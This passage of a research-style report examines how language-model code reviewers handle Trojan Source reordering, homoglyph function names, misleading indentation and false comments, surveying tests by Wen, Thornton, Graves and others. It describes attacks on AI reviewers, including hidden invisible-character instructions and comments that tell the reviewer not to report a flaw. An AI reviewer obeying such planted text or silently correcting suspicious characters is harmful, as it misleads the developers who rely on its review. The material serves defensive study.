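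The tokenizer also processes invisible characters, such as the right-to-left override, which is three bytes in UTF-8. Firestone and colleagues explain that a tokenizer could drop text it has no token for or replace it with a placeholder, and either would erase evidence. The models they examined, including the OpenAI, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, avoid this because their tokenizers can represent any single byte. Two strings with different bytes therefore get different tokens, as long as nothing alters the text beforehand.

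The GlassWorm string that looked empty on screen held 6,492 variation selectors. Each takes three or four bytes in UTF-8, so the string came to at least 19,476 bytes and probably thousands of tokens.

### Reading in stored order

A language model receives code as tokens in logical order, the order in which the compiler reads the file. In Boucher and Anderson's commenting-out example, a person sees a comment followed by a check that the user is an administrator, but the model receives the check as part of the comment, along with a few unusual tokens for the control characters.

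A model could therefore catch this attack without detecting the control characters. It only has to read the text in order and report that the security check never runs. The attack would mislead it the way it misleads a person only if the model worked out how the Bidirectional Algorithm displays the line and then relied on that displayed order.

This shortcut doesn't work for look-alike names. The names of the two `sayHello` functions differ by one letter, so a model that disregards that letter cannot tell which function a call refers to.

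### Why a model may not report what it receives

Language models used to be bad at reading words spelled with look-alike characters. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) found that such substitutions sharply reduced the performance of the best systems of the time but affected people only mildly or not at all. The paper treated this as a weakness and tried to give models information about what characters look like. In code review, the same weakness would be useful, because a model that cannot see that two names look alike has no reason to confuse them.

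Newer models handle strange input much better. Zheng and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) ordinary text split into unusual tokens. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept an average of 93.4% of its normal performance when the text was split randomly and 90.8% when every character was a separate token. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%.

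The experiment did not swap any letters, but it is relevant to code review because it suggests that a model can detect that something is wrong with its input and still give an answer that shows no sign of it. The models seemed to treat the odd splits as misspellings. Versions without instruction training tried to imitate the supposed mistakes and produced nonsense, while the instruction-tuned versions answered the question in fluent text.

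Look-alike letters seem to have a similar effect. paultendo put them into documents such as contracts and reports. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 understood every document, even with 57% of the characters replaced, but didn't indicate that anything was unusual. paultendo publishes a tool for finding such characters, so has an interest in the problem. The documents were also prose, and a model that reads a Cyrillic а as a Latin a recovers what the writer of a contract meant, but gets the wrong program when it does the same with code.

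Models may also represent meaning largely independently of the alphabet. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) compared a model's internal features for the same sentences in Latin and Cyrillic script and found them similar. Differences in the number of tokens explained almost none of the variation (correlation 0.055). Each sentence was written entirely in one script, so the result is only weak evidence about how models handle an English name containing one foreign letter.

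This tolerance has limits. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrote code to change its tokens but not its behavior, then gave both versions to nine code models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the best performer, changed its prediction 6.09% of the time overall and up to 60% of the time under one kind of rewrite. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that robustness to unusual splits varies by language. An odd character might therefore change a model's verdict on code without the model identifying the character as the reason.

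Training probably also makes a model less likely to comment on the code points in a line. Programmers rarely write about them, so the model has seen few reviews that mention them and far more about logic errors. It may still explain Trojan Source well when asked, but recalling the attack unprompted while reviewing an ordinary change is harder.

The instructions for a review can also lead the model to overlook look-alike characters. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for an AI reviewer that works on GitHub, says that by default the reviewer looks for bugs that would break production, "not formatting preferences or missing test coverage." It could easily mistake a strange letter in a name for a formatting matter. Projects can add their own rules, and one of Anthropic's sample rules requires evidence from the source for any statement about what code does, "not an inference from naming."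 That rule happens to suit this problem, because look-alike names exploit such inferences.

### Three hypotheses

There are three plausible accounts of how a language model will do against deceptive code, and they lead to different predictions.

According to the character hypothesis, the model is not fooled by the trick because it receives stored characters instead of a picture. It should therefore follow reordered code as the compiler does and treat the two `sayHello` functions as separate. Receiving characters does not help it with misleading indentation.

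According to the inheritance hypothesis, the model has learned to read code as people do because people wrote most of its training text. In that text, a look-alike letter is usually a mistake and the layout nearly always matches the structure, so the model should treat the two names as the same and trust the indentation. The prediction for reordering is weaker because training text is also in stored order, so the model has had little chance to learn to read lines as they appear on screen. At most, it might ignore the control characters as noise and assume that a familiar-looking security check works.

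The harness hypothesis is that whether a model catches a trick depends on the text, context and tools it gets from the surrounding software. If so, the same model should catch a trick with one set-up and miss it with another.

| Hypothesis | Reordering and invisible characters | Look-alike names | Misleading indentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Follows the stored text and catches the change | Treats the names as different | No advantage |
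| Inheritance | Ignores the odd characters and may assume familiar code works | Treats the names as the same | Trusts the layout |
| Harness | Depends on whether the characters survive and whether the input is text or an image | Depends on the same things, and on whether both definitions are included | Depends on access to a parser, formatter or compiler |

Each could be right about a different family. Based on the mechanism alone, reordering should be the easiest for a model that receives unaltered text, because it only has to read the text in order. Look-alike names should be harder, because the model must not correct them, even though such corrections are nearly always helpful elsewhere.

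### When the harness cleans the text

Software often removes or standardises unusual characters before passing text on. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, warns that this can happen before a security check runs, so the check receives text without the original characters. Schwarz recommends comparing the raw bytes with the cleaned text.

The effect of cleaning the input depends on how the code was disguised. If a harness deletes the control characters that make a line display out of order, the rest of the line keeps its stored order, so the model reads the code that will run and loses only the evidence of tampering.

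Other deletions change the program. In the variant where an invisible character breaks the marker that ends a comment, deleting the character repairs the marker, so the text after it reaches the model as live code even though the compiler treats it as a comment. Two strings that differ only by a zero-width space become equal, so a comparison that fails in the real program appears to succeed.

Replacing look-alikes with Latin letters is the most damaging for review because it gives two functions the same name, and the model cannot recover the difference from the cleaned text. NFKC normalisation would not make this replacement, but paultendo's tool can. paultendo recommends applying the tool before a document reaches a model, which makes sense for contracts, but a code reviewer would also need the tool's list of what it found or the original file.

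### Missing context

A harness that passes on only the diff may leave out the definitions that would expose a look-alike name.

Reviewers now use more context from outside the diff. In October 2025, GitHub announced that Copilot's reviewer could call tools to collect related code, the directory structure and references (GitHub, 2025). The reviewer moved fully to this design in March 2026, according to *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (GitHub, 2026).

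What the model receives still varies. According to GitHub's documentation, if the service that runs these tools is unavailable or fails, Copilot still produces a review, but without the extra context. Copilot also skips some file types, including logs, SVG images and dependency management files. Since June, administrators have been able to exclude other paths too, which GitHub (2026) presents as a way to keep private or irrelevant material out of reviews. Two reviews with no comments may therefore be based on very different amounts of code.

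A model that searches for a function's definition can find the wrong function. An exact search for `sayHello` with a Latin H finds only the function whose name has a Latin H. Zheng and colleagues noticed that models produce text split into tokens in the usual way even after reading text split in an unusual way. If a model likewise types the usual letter in its search, it will find the harmless function and conclude that the call is safe. Copying the name from the file would avoid this.

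### Screenshots

Some models accept images as well as text. *Seeing is Coding* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model processes a picture of code. The model divides the image into small squares, for example 14 pixels on each side, converts each into a list of numbers, and often combines neighbouring squares. The picture does not contain the stored characters, so if a font draws Latin H and Cyrillic Н identically, no model could tell from the picture which letter is in the file.

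A screenshot of reordered code likewise shows the displayed order if the software that rendered it applies the Bidirectional Algorithm. The model would then see the code in the same order as a person does. A screenshot of a GitHub page may also have an advantage over plain text, because it would include any warning banner.

Developers can use far fewer tokens by giving a model a shrunken image of code instead of the text. Shi and colleagues tested seven models and found that several understood code about as well from images as from text. Gemini-3-Pro answered 79.5% of questions about code correctly from images that used one-eighth as many tokens, and 74.8% from text.

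In the same study, models had to copy out code exactly. Even when the images were full size, most models made small errors, such as confusing similar characters or leaving out punctuation. These errors did little harm in tasks such as summarising code, where the general logic was enough. A high score on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model would notice one wrong letter, even in a font that draws it slightly differently from the correct one.

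A review that starts with text may also come to include images. Copilot's reviewer has access by default to Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser. An agent with both the page and the stored file could compare them, but it would need a reason to.

### What tools change

In a coding agent, according to a UT Austin lecture, the model chooses the next step, the harness checks permission and passes the request on, and the operating system runs the command. The output then becomes part of the model's next input, so a tool can spell out in ordinary letters a difference that the model might otherwise overlook.

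An agent with a shell can print a file's code points, which shows the false H as U+041D. A parser shows which statements belong to a condition and where each comment ends. Compiling the code can trigger the warnings described earlier, and running it can reveal unexpected behavior.

Each of these works only if something prompts the agent to use it. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) found that models almost never followed instructions hidden in invisible characters when they had neither a hint nor a code tool, and that some nearly always did when they had both. Reporting a hidden instruction is a different task from following one, but in both the model has to recognise that the characters matter before a tool can help.

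Anthropic's reviewer has the same limit. Several agents look for different kinds of problems, and a verification step checks their findings against how the code behaves. This step removes false positives, but it has nothing to check if none of the agents flagged a problem.

A harness can avoid the problem by running certain tools every time. GitHub's *Linter integration with Copilot code review now in public preview* (2025) describes feeding results from two linters, ESLint and PMD, into Copilot's reviews alongside those from CodeQL, GitHub's own code analyser. Warnings from these tools reach the reviewer whether or not the model noticed anything. A catch made this way is partly due to a fixed rule, whose strengths and limits are separate from the model's.

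### Indentation

Misleading indentation uses no hidden characters, so it reaches the model intact. Catching it depends on whether the model works out the code's structure from the language's grammar or from the layout.

*TokDrift* points out that tokenizers split text according to how often sequences occur, so tokens often don't match the units of a programming language's grammar. The token sequence doesn't mark the second `goto fail` in Apple's code as outside the condition, so the model has to apply C's rule that an `if` without braces controls only the next statement.

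A model that inferred code's structure from its indentation would be right nearly every time, because indentation determines structure in Python and most C programmers keep theirs accurate. Apple's flaw is one of the rare exceptions. It is also famous, so a model might recognise it from articles without working out the structure.

Changing only the layout of code would test whether a model relies on layout to interpret it. Correcting a C function's indentation doesn't change what the function does, so a model that then describes the function differently was relying on the layout. Giving the model an image of the code would probably increase that reliance, since Shi and colleagues list indentation depth among the visual patterns from which models learn to interpret code.

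Misleading indentation is simpler for tools to handle than look-alike names, because neither a formatter nor GCC's indentation warning needs a list of suspicious characters or a judgement about which alphabet a programmer meant to use.

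## What have tests of language models found?

Nobody appears to have published a test of current language models on reordered, look-alike or misleadingly indented code. The closest study altered the characters in JavaScript programs and questioned GPT models released in 2023 and 2024. A blogger also gave one of Boucher and Anderson's examples to a few chatbots. Most of the other evidence comes from related subjects, such as code with its layout removed and comments that misdescribe the code.

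### Altered JavaScript

In *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, Wen, Zhu and Chen took 300 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, each with a description and a JavaScript solution. They altered the characters in the solution but not the description, then asked a model whether the two matched. The model could answer only "Yes" or "No".

They altered the code in four ways, all meant to leave it looking the same on screen:

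- storing part of the program backwards, with a direction override to display it the right way round
- adding a zero-width character after each ordinary one
- adding extra letters with backspace characters that hide them
- replacing letters with homoglyphs

Each alteration came in five strengths. The mildest covered the first 20% of the program and the strongest covered all of it.

The models were two versions of GPT-3.5, from June 2023 and January 2024, and a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. All three answered "Yes" every time the code was unaltered. The table gives the percentage of "Yes" answers at the mildest strength, then at the strongest.

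| Alteration | GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 73 → 16 | 46 → 22 | 1 → 2 |
| Zero-width characters | 66 → 48 | 66 → 57 | 1 → 0 |
| Backspaces | 60 → 15 | 35 → 11 | 1 → 1 |
| Homoglyphs | 87 → 68 | 84 → 64 | 1 → 0 |

The GPT-3.5 models generally answered "Yes" less often as the alterations covered more of the program. GPT-4o almost always answered "No", even when the alteration covered little of the program. It gave only 10 to 15 "Yes" answers out of 1,500 for each kind of alteration.

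Homoglyphs seem to have affected the older models least, but the comparison is uneven. Many characters have no suitable look-alike, so the homoglyph versions contained fewer changes than the others at the same nominal strength.

### Was "No" the wrong answer?

Wen and colleagues always counted "Yes" as correct, because a person looking at the altered code would still see a program that matched its description. In effect, they graded the models on the code's displayed meaning.

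A security reviewer needs to know the executed meaning, and most of these altered programs probably would not run. JavaScript does not recognise the keyword `function` if it contains a Cyrillic letter, for example. "No" would therefore have been a reasonable answer from a model that read the stored text strictly, or from one that detected the hidden characters and would not vouch for the code, but it would have counted as a failure in both cases.

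If "No" counts as the right answer for altered code, the ranking reverses. GPT-4o answered "No" 5,949 times out of 6,000 (99%), while the older models did so 49% and 55% of the time.

That isn't a detection rate either, because a bare "No" could mean that GPT-4o noticed the special characters or that it found the code broken or unreadable. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these, but they still conclude that GPT-4o detects special characters very accurately, and they suggest that OpenAI had added fixed safeguards to it. The results fit that explanation, but they would fit equally well if GPT-4o simply read the stored text more literally.

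The perfect scores on unaltered code are also weak evidence that the models understood the programs. Every description was true, so a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%. The study would have needed some false descriptions to rule this out.

It also reports a confidence score, which for GPT-4o adds almost nothing. Each answer scored as wrong counted as minus 100 in the average, however sure the model was. GPT-4o's score on altered code was therefore around minus 18%, and would have been the same whether the model was certain of its "No" or nearly undecided.

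The biggest limitation for code review is how heavily the programs were altered. An attacker wants the program to still run and wants to change as little of it as possible. The false `sayHello`, for example, differs from the real one by a single letter. GPT-4o did not accept a program with hundreds of odd characters, but that is weak evidence that it would have caught that letter.

### One example, eight chatbots

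In *Trojan War against State-of-the-Art LLMs*, the blogger devansh instead tested chatbots with a working Trojan Source program, the early-return example. Alice has a balance of 100, and a disguised `return` ends the function before it can subtract 50. The blogger told each chatbot that the program was syntactically correct Python and asked for its output without an explanation.

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had all correctly predicted the output of an ordinary version. The post shows results from eight chatbots for the deceptive version. Grok passed, while ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub Copilot, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3, Mistral Nemo and Qwen 2.5 failed.

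This counts against the character hypothesis, at least for those models. They only had to follow the program in its stored order, which would have stayed the same even if a chat interface had deleted the control characters.

The models probably failed because they predicted what such a program normally does. A function called `subtract_funds` that contains a subtraction nearly always subtracts, and one extra word at the end of a description is easy to miss. The output-only prompt may have contributed by discouraging the models from working through the program line by line. But the prompt can't explain every failure, because DeepSeek R1, which is trained to reason before it answers, also failed.

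The test is too small to support much more than this. It used one program, and the post reports no repeated runs, so a second attempt might have produced different results. The prompt also ruled out the most useful answer a reviewer could give, that the file contains hidden characters, so a model could have noticed them and still failed.

The post's broader conclusion about companies that sell AI code review goes beyond its tests, in which devansh asked chatbots to predict output rather than testing review products on a proposed change. The models are also now several generations old, so the results are of historical interest.

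### Reading text full of odd characters

Outside code, language models can be very good at reading corrupted text. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted several times as many invisible characters as there were visible ones, and many models still performed well. Some could also handle text in which nearly every word had its letters shuffled, which is almost unreadable to people.

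*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) put homoglyphs, or look-alike characters, into exam questions to try to make the text readable to students but not to models. The most popular models often recognised a homoglyph and replaced it with the ordinary character, but most failed to recognise one variant of the digit 7.

Correcting characters like this helps with an exam question, as it did with paultendo's contracts, but in a code review it could hide the difference between the two `sayHello` functions. A model reviewing code needs to mention the character before correcting it.

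Graves's experiment with hidden instructions comes closer to measuring whether models act on invisible text without being told it is there. Each of 30 trivia questions contained a hidden instruction to give a different answer from the one the visible question called for. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, produced 8,308 outputs in all.

With no hint and no code tool, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hint, they followed it 0–11% of the time. With both the tool and a hint explaining how to decode the text, the most responsive models followed it 98–100% of the time.

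The low figures do not show that the models missed the hidden instructions, because Graves counted a response only if it gave the hidden answer and not the visible one. A model that found the instruction and sensibly ignored it was scored the same as one that never found it.

### Code without layout

Researchers studying indentation have mostly tested whether models need it. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed indentation, line breaks and spaces from Java, C++ and C# programs wherever the language's grammar allowed. In Python they removed only optional spaces, because indentation and line breaks are part of its grammar. They then had ten models fill in a missing section of each program and used automatic tests to check whether the completed code worked.

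Removing the layout made little difference on average. DeepSeek-V3, for example, succeeded 79.1% of the time with normal layout and 80.0% without it. Pan and colleagues conclude that developers can remove the layout before sending code to a model. Doing so cut the number of input tokens by about a quarter.

This is mildly encouraging for code like Apple's "goto fail". If a model can complete a C++ program squeezed onto a few lines, it must be getting the structure from braces and semicolons, at least when the layout doesn't show it.

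But the indentation in Apple's code was wrong rather than missing. Another result in the same study suggests that models that cope with missing layout may still be misled by wrong layout. Gemini 1.5 did significantly worse when Pan and colleagues removed only one element of the layout, such as the line breaks, and it handled this partial layout less well than no layout at all. The results for Claude 3.7 and GPT-4 hardly changed.

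### Missing names and misleading names

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) directly measured how the effect of misleading names in code differs from that of meaningless ones. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, they asked models to predict the output of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions. They replaced the names with meaningless ones in one version, and with names that suggested the wrong purpose in another.

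An earlier study gave the same functions to 50 computer science undergraduates, so the models can be roughly compared with people. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for the students and three of the seven models. The other four models scored below 14% on all three versions, which is too low for the differences to be very informative.

| Who predicted the output | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
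|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 |
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |

Removing the meaning from names barely hurt the two best models' scores, and Llama's score improved. Misleading names lowered those two models' scores by 11 or 12 points compared with the original names. So a model that does well without meaningful names may still follow misleading ones. If indentation works the same way, we can learn little from Pan and colleagues' results about how models would handle code like Apple's.

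Misleading names lowered the students' scores by only about two points. The students with the most programming experience scored higher with misleading names (55.6%) than with the original ones (40.5%). Le and colleagues suggest that experts rely less on names and more on structure. That is plausible, but the experts were a subset of 50 students, so the improvement could be chance.

These results don't show that people in general are harder to mislead than models. All seven models were small, with at most about eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the strongest current models are far more capable. The model scores also seem to pool results from 21 prompts, some of which deliberately made the task harder in ways the students didn't face, such as limiting the answer to 50 tokens.

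The false names were also ordinary, readable words. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of people and language models on reordered text, look-alike names or misleading indentation, so any claim that models are better or worse than human reviewers at catching them is a guess.

### Omitted braces and a misplaced "else"

The most recent test of anything like Apple's flaw is a small pilot, *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor, 2026). It used pairs of C++ samples prepared from code in three widely used libraries. The two samples in each pair behaved identically, but only one contained an "atom of confusion", a small pattern known to make programmers misread code. These patterns included omitted braces.

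The pilot used the default models in the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) and GitHub Copilot (Claude Haiku 4.5), and added Gemini Flash 3.5 for predicting output. ChatGPT and Copilot each predicted the output correctly for all five samples when the code had braces, and for four when it didn't.

One lost answer per model could easily be chance. The pilot also varied the braces rather than the indentation, so it did not test whether the models would be misled by indentation that contradicted the code. In a separate task with 20 samples per pattern, ChatGPT and Copilot could reliably add or remove optional braces without changing what the code did. They can evidently follow C++'s rule about braces, but the task did not test whether they apply it when nobody has drawn attention to it.

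The largest drop came when the samples contained whole numbers that begin with a zero. In C++, these numbers are in base eight, so `013` means eleven. ChatGPT's score fell from five out of five to two, and Copilot's fell to four. The errors came from reading the numbers as base ten.

The displayed and executed meanings differ only slightly here, and all the characters involved are visible. The models made the mistake that a hurried person would make, as the inheritance hypothesis predicts, even though they had every character they needed to avoid it.

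The same models did much better when van de Wetering and colleagues asked them to explain code instead of predicting its output. Their explanations were correct for nearly every pattern, and 90% were correct even for base-eight numbers. An explanation can correctly describe a function's purpose without depending on the exact value of one number. In code review, a fluent and correct summary of a change is therefore weak evidence that the model has worked out what each line does.

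*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) measured the perplexity of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 72 pairs of Java snippets, one confusing and one clean. As a model reads, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity, in its simplest form, is one divided by the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so an unexpected token has a high perplexity. The confusing patterns included omitted braces and altered indentation.

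The researchers compared the results with brain recordings, taken in earlier research, from 24 programmers who had read the same snippets. *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024) gives a misleadingly indented `else` as an example of such confusion. The `else` follows two nested `if` statements and is indented to look like part of the outer one, but it belongs to the inner one. Someone who trusts the indentation gets the wrong answer, 7. *Atoms of Confusion in Java* also lists a snippet of this kind, with the braces missing, among those that confused people.

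The model's perplexity was higher at the confusing spots than at the matching spots in the clean code. In the confusing snippets, perplexity also tended to be higher where the programmers' brains showed a stronger sign of confusion (correlation 0.47). In the clean snippets, perplexity and the brain signal were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

Some of the same code therefore seems to be unexpected to both people and the model. But a model might interpret an unexpected line correctly or misinterpret an ordinary one, so surprise doesn't show whether it misunderstood the code. The published figures also combine eleven patterns, so they don't establish how strongly indentation alone affected the model.

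Abdelsalam and colleagues then used peaks in perplexity to find confusing code automatically, and located 64% of the known patterns. They discarded peaks at names, control-flow statements and punctuation, since names, for instance, are often unpredictable when they first appear, even when they aren't confusing. Discarding these peaks makes the method less suited to finding deceptive code, because a look-alike letter would show up in a name, and a misplaced statement would probably show up around control flow.

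### Comments that lie about the code

A comment can contradict the code, for example by claiming that a dangerous command is safe. Because both are visible, tests with false comments help show whether a model follows the code or the comment.

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known security flaw. The same code appeared with different comments or none. Some comments were accurate, while others falsely claimed that a security team had approved the code, or told the reviewer not to report the flaw. The study ran 14,012 evaluations, including tests of possible defences.

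False comments made no statistically significant difference to the share of flaws any model found. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% without comments and 94% with the main set of false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 91.9% in both cases. The weakest model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, found 53% without comments and 58% with the false ones. More elaborate false comments, with invented reviewers or references to real security standards, misled the models no more than simple ones did.

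Thornton also lists 14 cases in which one of the five commercial models found a flaw in the bare code but missed it when a false comment was present. In 13 other cases, one of these models found a flaw with the false comment present that it had missed in the bare code. Each model reviewed each version once, so many of these changes in both directions may be ordinary variation between runs rather than effects of the comments.

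The scoring may have hidden a small effect. A response counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for the flaw, and some false comments named the flaw they denied. A model that repeated "no SQL injection risk" could have received credit for finding SQL injection. Thornton checked a sample of responses and found one such echo among 14 replies to the more elaborate comments. This suggests that the problem was uncommon, but 14 replies are too few to be sure.

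Every program contained a flaw and the study did not measure false positives, so a reviewer that called everything dangerous would have scored well. The programs were short, typically 15 to 60 lines, and Thornton wrote them for the test.

Other research has found models easier to mislead. *CodeCrash* (2025) added false comments and printed messages to code, then asked models to reason about what the code does. Thornton gives the average drop in performance as 23.2%. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-72B worked through a function correctly almost to the end, then treated the text of a printed message as part of the program's logic, although the message only appeared on the screen.

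The different tasks may explain the different results. Thornton suggests that finding a security flaw may depend on recognising a familiar pattern, such as user input pasted into a database command, which is present whatever the comment says. Predicting a program's output requires tracking every step, which gives a false statement more chances to interfere.

If that explanation is right, resistance to false comments may not carry over to Trojan Source attacks. A call to the wrong `sayHello` does not look like a known kind of vulnerability, and neither does Apple's extra `goto fail`, unless the model already knows about that bug. To catch either one, a model has to work out what the code does, which is closer to the task in *CodeCrash*.

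False comments sometimes mislead models in security reviews. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Cloudflare warns of AI code review prompt injection* that Cloudflare had tested seven models on malicious scripts and found that comments could steer them towards calling the scripts harmless. More generally, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* that models detect fewer vulnerabilities when the surrounding text presents the code as safe.

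Thornton also tried several defences. Deleting the comments before the review lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93% to 89%, probably because some comments had helped the model understand the code. Telling models to treat comments as untrusted worked better, and cut the 14 apparent deceptions to four.

The most effective defence was to run a static analysis tool, such as a linter, and include its warnings in the prompt for the model to verify. The commercial models that Thornton tested this way found 96.9% of the flaws, including 27 of 57 that they had previously missed. The benchmark favoured this method, because Thornton had confirmed in advance that static analysis could detect every flaw in it.

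## What can a language model add to a plain character scan?

A character scan is the simplest check for unusual characters to run before a model. If the scan already finds them, a model is worth adding only if it does something the scan can't.

### What a scan does

A character scan compares each code point in a file with a list and reports the location of each match. The Rust Security Response WG's list, for example, has only nine entries. The scan requires no knowledge of the programming language. It produces the same result every time, so anyone can check it by running the scan again.

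Fixed rules are also very fast. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed rules with a small language model for approving the actions of coding agents. The rules took about 31.5 microseconds per decision, while the model took 142 milliseconds.

But a scan finds only the characters on its list. Rust's list of nine omits the direction marks, including the one in Leroy and Davis's example of a left shift that looks like a right shift. On the day of the disclosure, Jakub Wilk asked on the oss-sec mailing list whether Rust's developers had meant to leave some direction characters out of their patch. The missing characters are easy to add, but no list of characters can help with misleading indentation.

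A match also reveals nothing about intent. The same character could belong to an attack, a Hebrew comment or a security tool's test file.

### Searching all of GitHub

Before publishing their attack, Boucher and Anderson checked whether anyone was already using it. They wrote a search pattern for bidirectional control characters left open in comments and strings. GitHub ran it on every public commit of source code it received from January to mid-October 2021, excluding markup languages.

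The search covered more than a billion commits and matched 7,444. Those led to 2,096 different files that were still public that October.

Boucher and Anderson judged 98.8% of the results to be false positives. Some files had a direction character at the start of a file path. Others contained malformed strings in languages written from right to left, or direction characters in translated message templates. They suspect that most came from developer tools that insert these characters incorrectly to make text run in a particular direction.

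The other 1.2% used techniques similar to Trojan Source, but mostly not to attack anyone:

- Slither, a tool that checks smart contracts for flaws, looked for right-to-left overrides and included an example that swapped two variables on screen.
- Several JavaScript files used direction characters to make their code harder to read, which is not necessarily malicious.
- Two organisations that had received the confidential report were trying out the attack in public.
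- Several programs generated misleading file names, an older trick that makes a harmful file look like a harmless type.

The last group is the most worrying, but those programs disguise file names rather than source code. Boucher and Anderson describe no case of someone using the attack to get code past a project's reviewers.

The 98.8% figure is the share of warnings that were false, not the share of harmless code that triggers a warning. Only about seven commits in a million matched. At that rate, a project with 10,000 commits a year would get a match about once every 13 years, but matches are not spread evenly, and a project with a lot of Arabic text would probably get more.

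Boucher and Anderson warn that their result doesn't mean the same check would produce a high rate of false positives in a compiler, editor or forge. They expect developer tools to start closing their direction characters properly as defences spread.

Error rates can change a great deal between settings. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) compared three scanners that look for passwords and keys left in code. On its artificial examples, one scanner had the smallest share of correct warnings. On 292,527 lines from four real projects, the same scanner gave the fewest warnings (0.034 per thousand lines, compared with 0.208 and 0.233 for the others), but all ten were false.

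### Searching Rust's packages

The Rust team searched crates.io packages published up to 17 October 2021 and found the characters in only five, none of which used them maliciously. This search was broader than the GitHub search in one respect, because it looked for any use of the listed characters, whether or not they were left open.

All of those matches were therefore false alarms if the aim was to find attacks. But a person could check five packages without a model, so the number of warnings matters as much as the share that are false.

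The clean result covers only the characters on the list, so the registry may still have contained look-alike names or misleading indentation.

### How many false warnings are too many?

In November 2021, Emacs developers debated whether the compiler for Emacs Lisp, the editor's own programming language, should warn about every direction character. Zaretskii objected in *Unicode confusables and reordering characters considered harmful, a simple solution* (2021) that nearly all such warnings would be false, which is "a bad idea for a security feature." Emacs could already detect suspicious uses of the characters, so Zaretskii preferred to warn only about those.

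Stefan Kangas, another developer, thought it reasonable to ask people to add one line to the rare files that need direction characters. Zaretskii replied that this would show too little concern for people who program in right-to-left languages.

A reviewer of LLVM's check for look-alike names similarly objected that it ignored confusion between 1, l and I, and so seemed to treat other alphabets as dangerous and the Latin alphabet as safe. Another participant sympathised but preferred to follow Unicode's published rules.

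Zaretskii's narrower rule seems better for Emacs, whose users write in many languages. Kangas's rule is easier to check and would cause little trouble in a project with no right-to-left text.

### Could a model sort the warnings?

A model could read each flagged file and decide whether a person should look at it. The following hypothetical example uses the number of files from the GitHub search and made-up error rates for the model.

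If the 1.2% applies to files, about 25 of the 2,096 deserve attention and 2,071 do not. Suppose the model flags 95% of the files that deserve attention and 5% of the rest for human review. A person would then receive about 24 files that deserve attention and 104 that don't, so roughly one in five flagged files would deserve attention.

| Harmless files wrongly passed on | Files that matter | Harmless files | Share that matters |
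|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 104 | 19% |
| 1% | 24 | 21 | 53% |
| 0.1% | 24 | 2 | 92% |

Even at the 5% error rate, the model would save a lot of work by reducing the number of files to check from 2,096 to 128. Most of those 128 would still be harmless, because harmless files so heavily outnumber harmful ones at the start. Reducing the error rate to 1% would help far more than catching the one file the model missed.

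The scan has already done most of the filtering. If a model with a 1% error rate had read all billion commits by itself, it would have raised about ten million false alarms.

The calculation probably overstates the model's benefit for two reasons. First, "deserves attention" includes harmless oddities such as Slither's example, so there may be no real attacks for even an excellent model to find. Second, it compares the model only with the raw scan, which a programmer could improve without a model. Many of the false positives had a few recurring causes, and the programmer could, for example, write an exception for direction characters at the start of file paths.

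### What a parser can settle

Some questions that a scan can't answer need a parser rather than a model. Leroy and Davis describe three ways to check for look-alike names, each of which needs more knowledge of the program:

1. An editor that can pick out names compares those in a single file.
2. An editor that also knows which files belong to the project compares names across all of them.
3. A compiler compares only names that are visible at the same point in the program, including those from libraries.

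The second check can produce false warnings. In Leroy and Davis's example, it flags an ordinary Latin `c` in one file because another file has a variable named with a Cyrillic `с`, although the two can never be confused in the running program. The third check avoids these warnings but is the hardest to build. Leroy and Davis think the second check's extra warnings would still often point to real mistakes, and Rust's compiler uses this approach.

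They also recommend a warning when a comment contains text that looks like its closing marker. They advise against the equivalent warning for strings, because ordinary text often contains curly quotation marks that resemble the straight ones around a string. A tool therefore has to distinguish comments from strings to follow this advice.

Misleading indentation is also a job for a parser, like the one behind GCC's indentation warning.

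A language model might be able to judge the meaning and purpose of code, which neither a list of characters nor a grammar can do. It might identify the strange line in Slither as an example for a security check, or detect that a change described as a spelling correction also replaces a password function.

### Comparing the original with a cleaned copy

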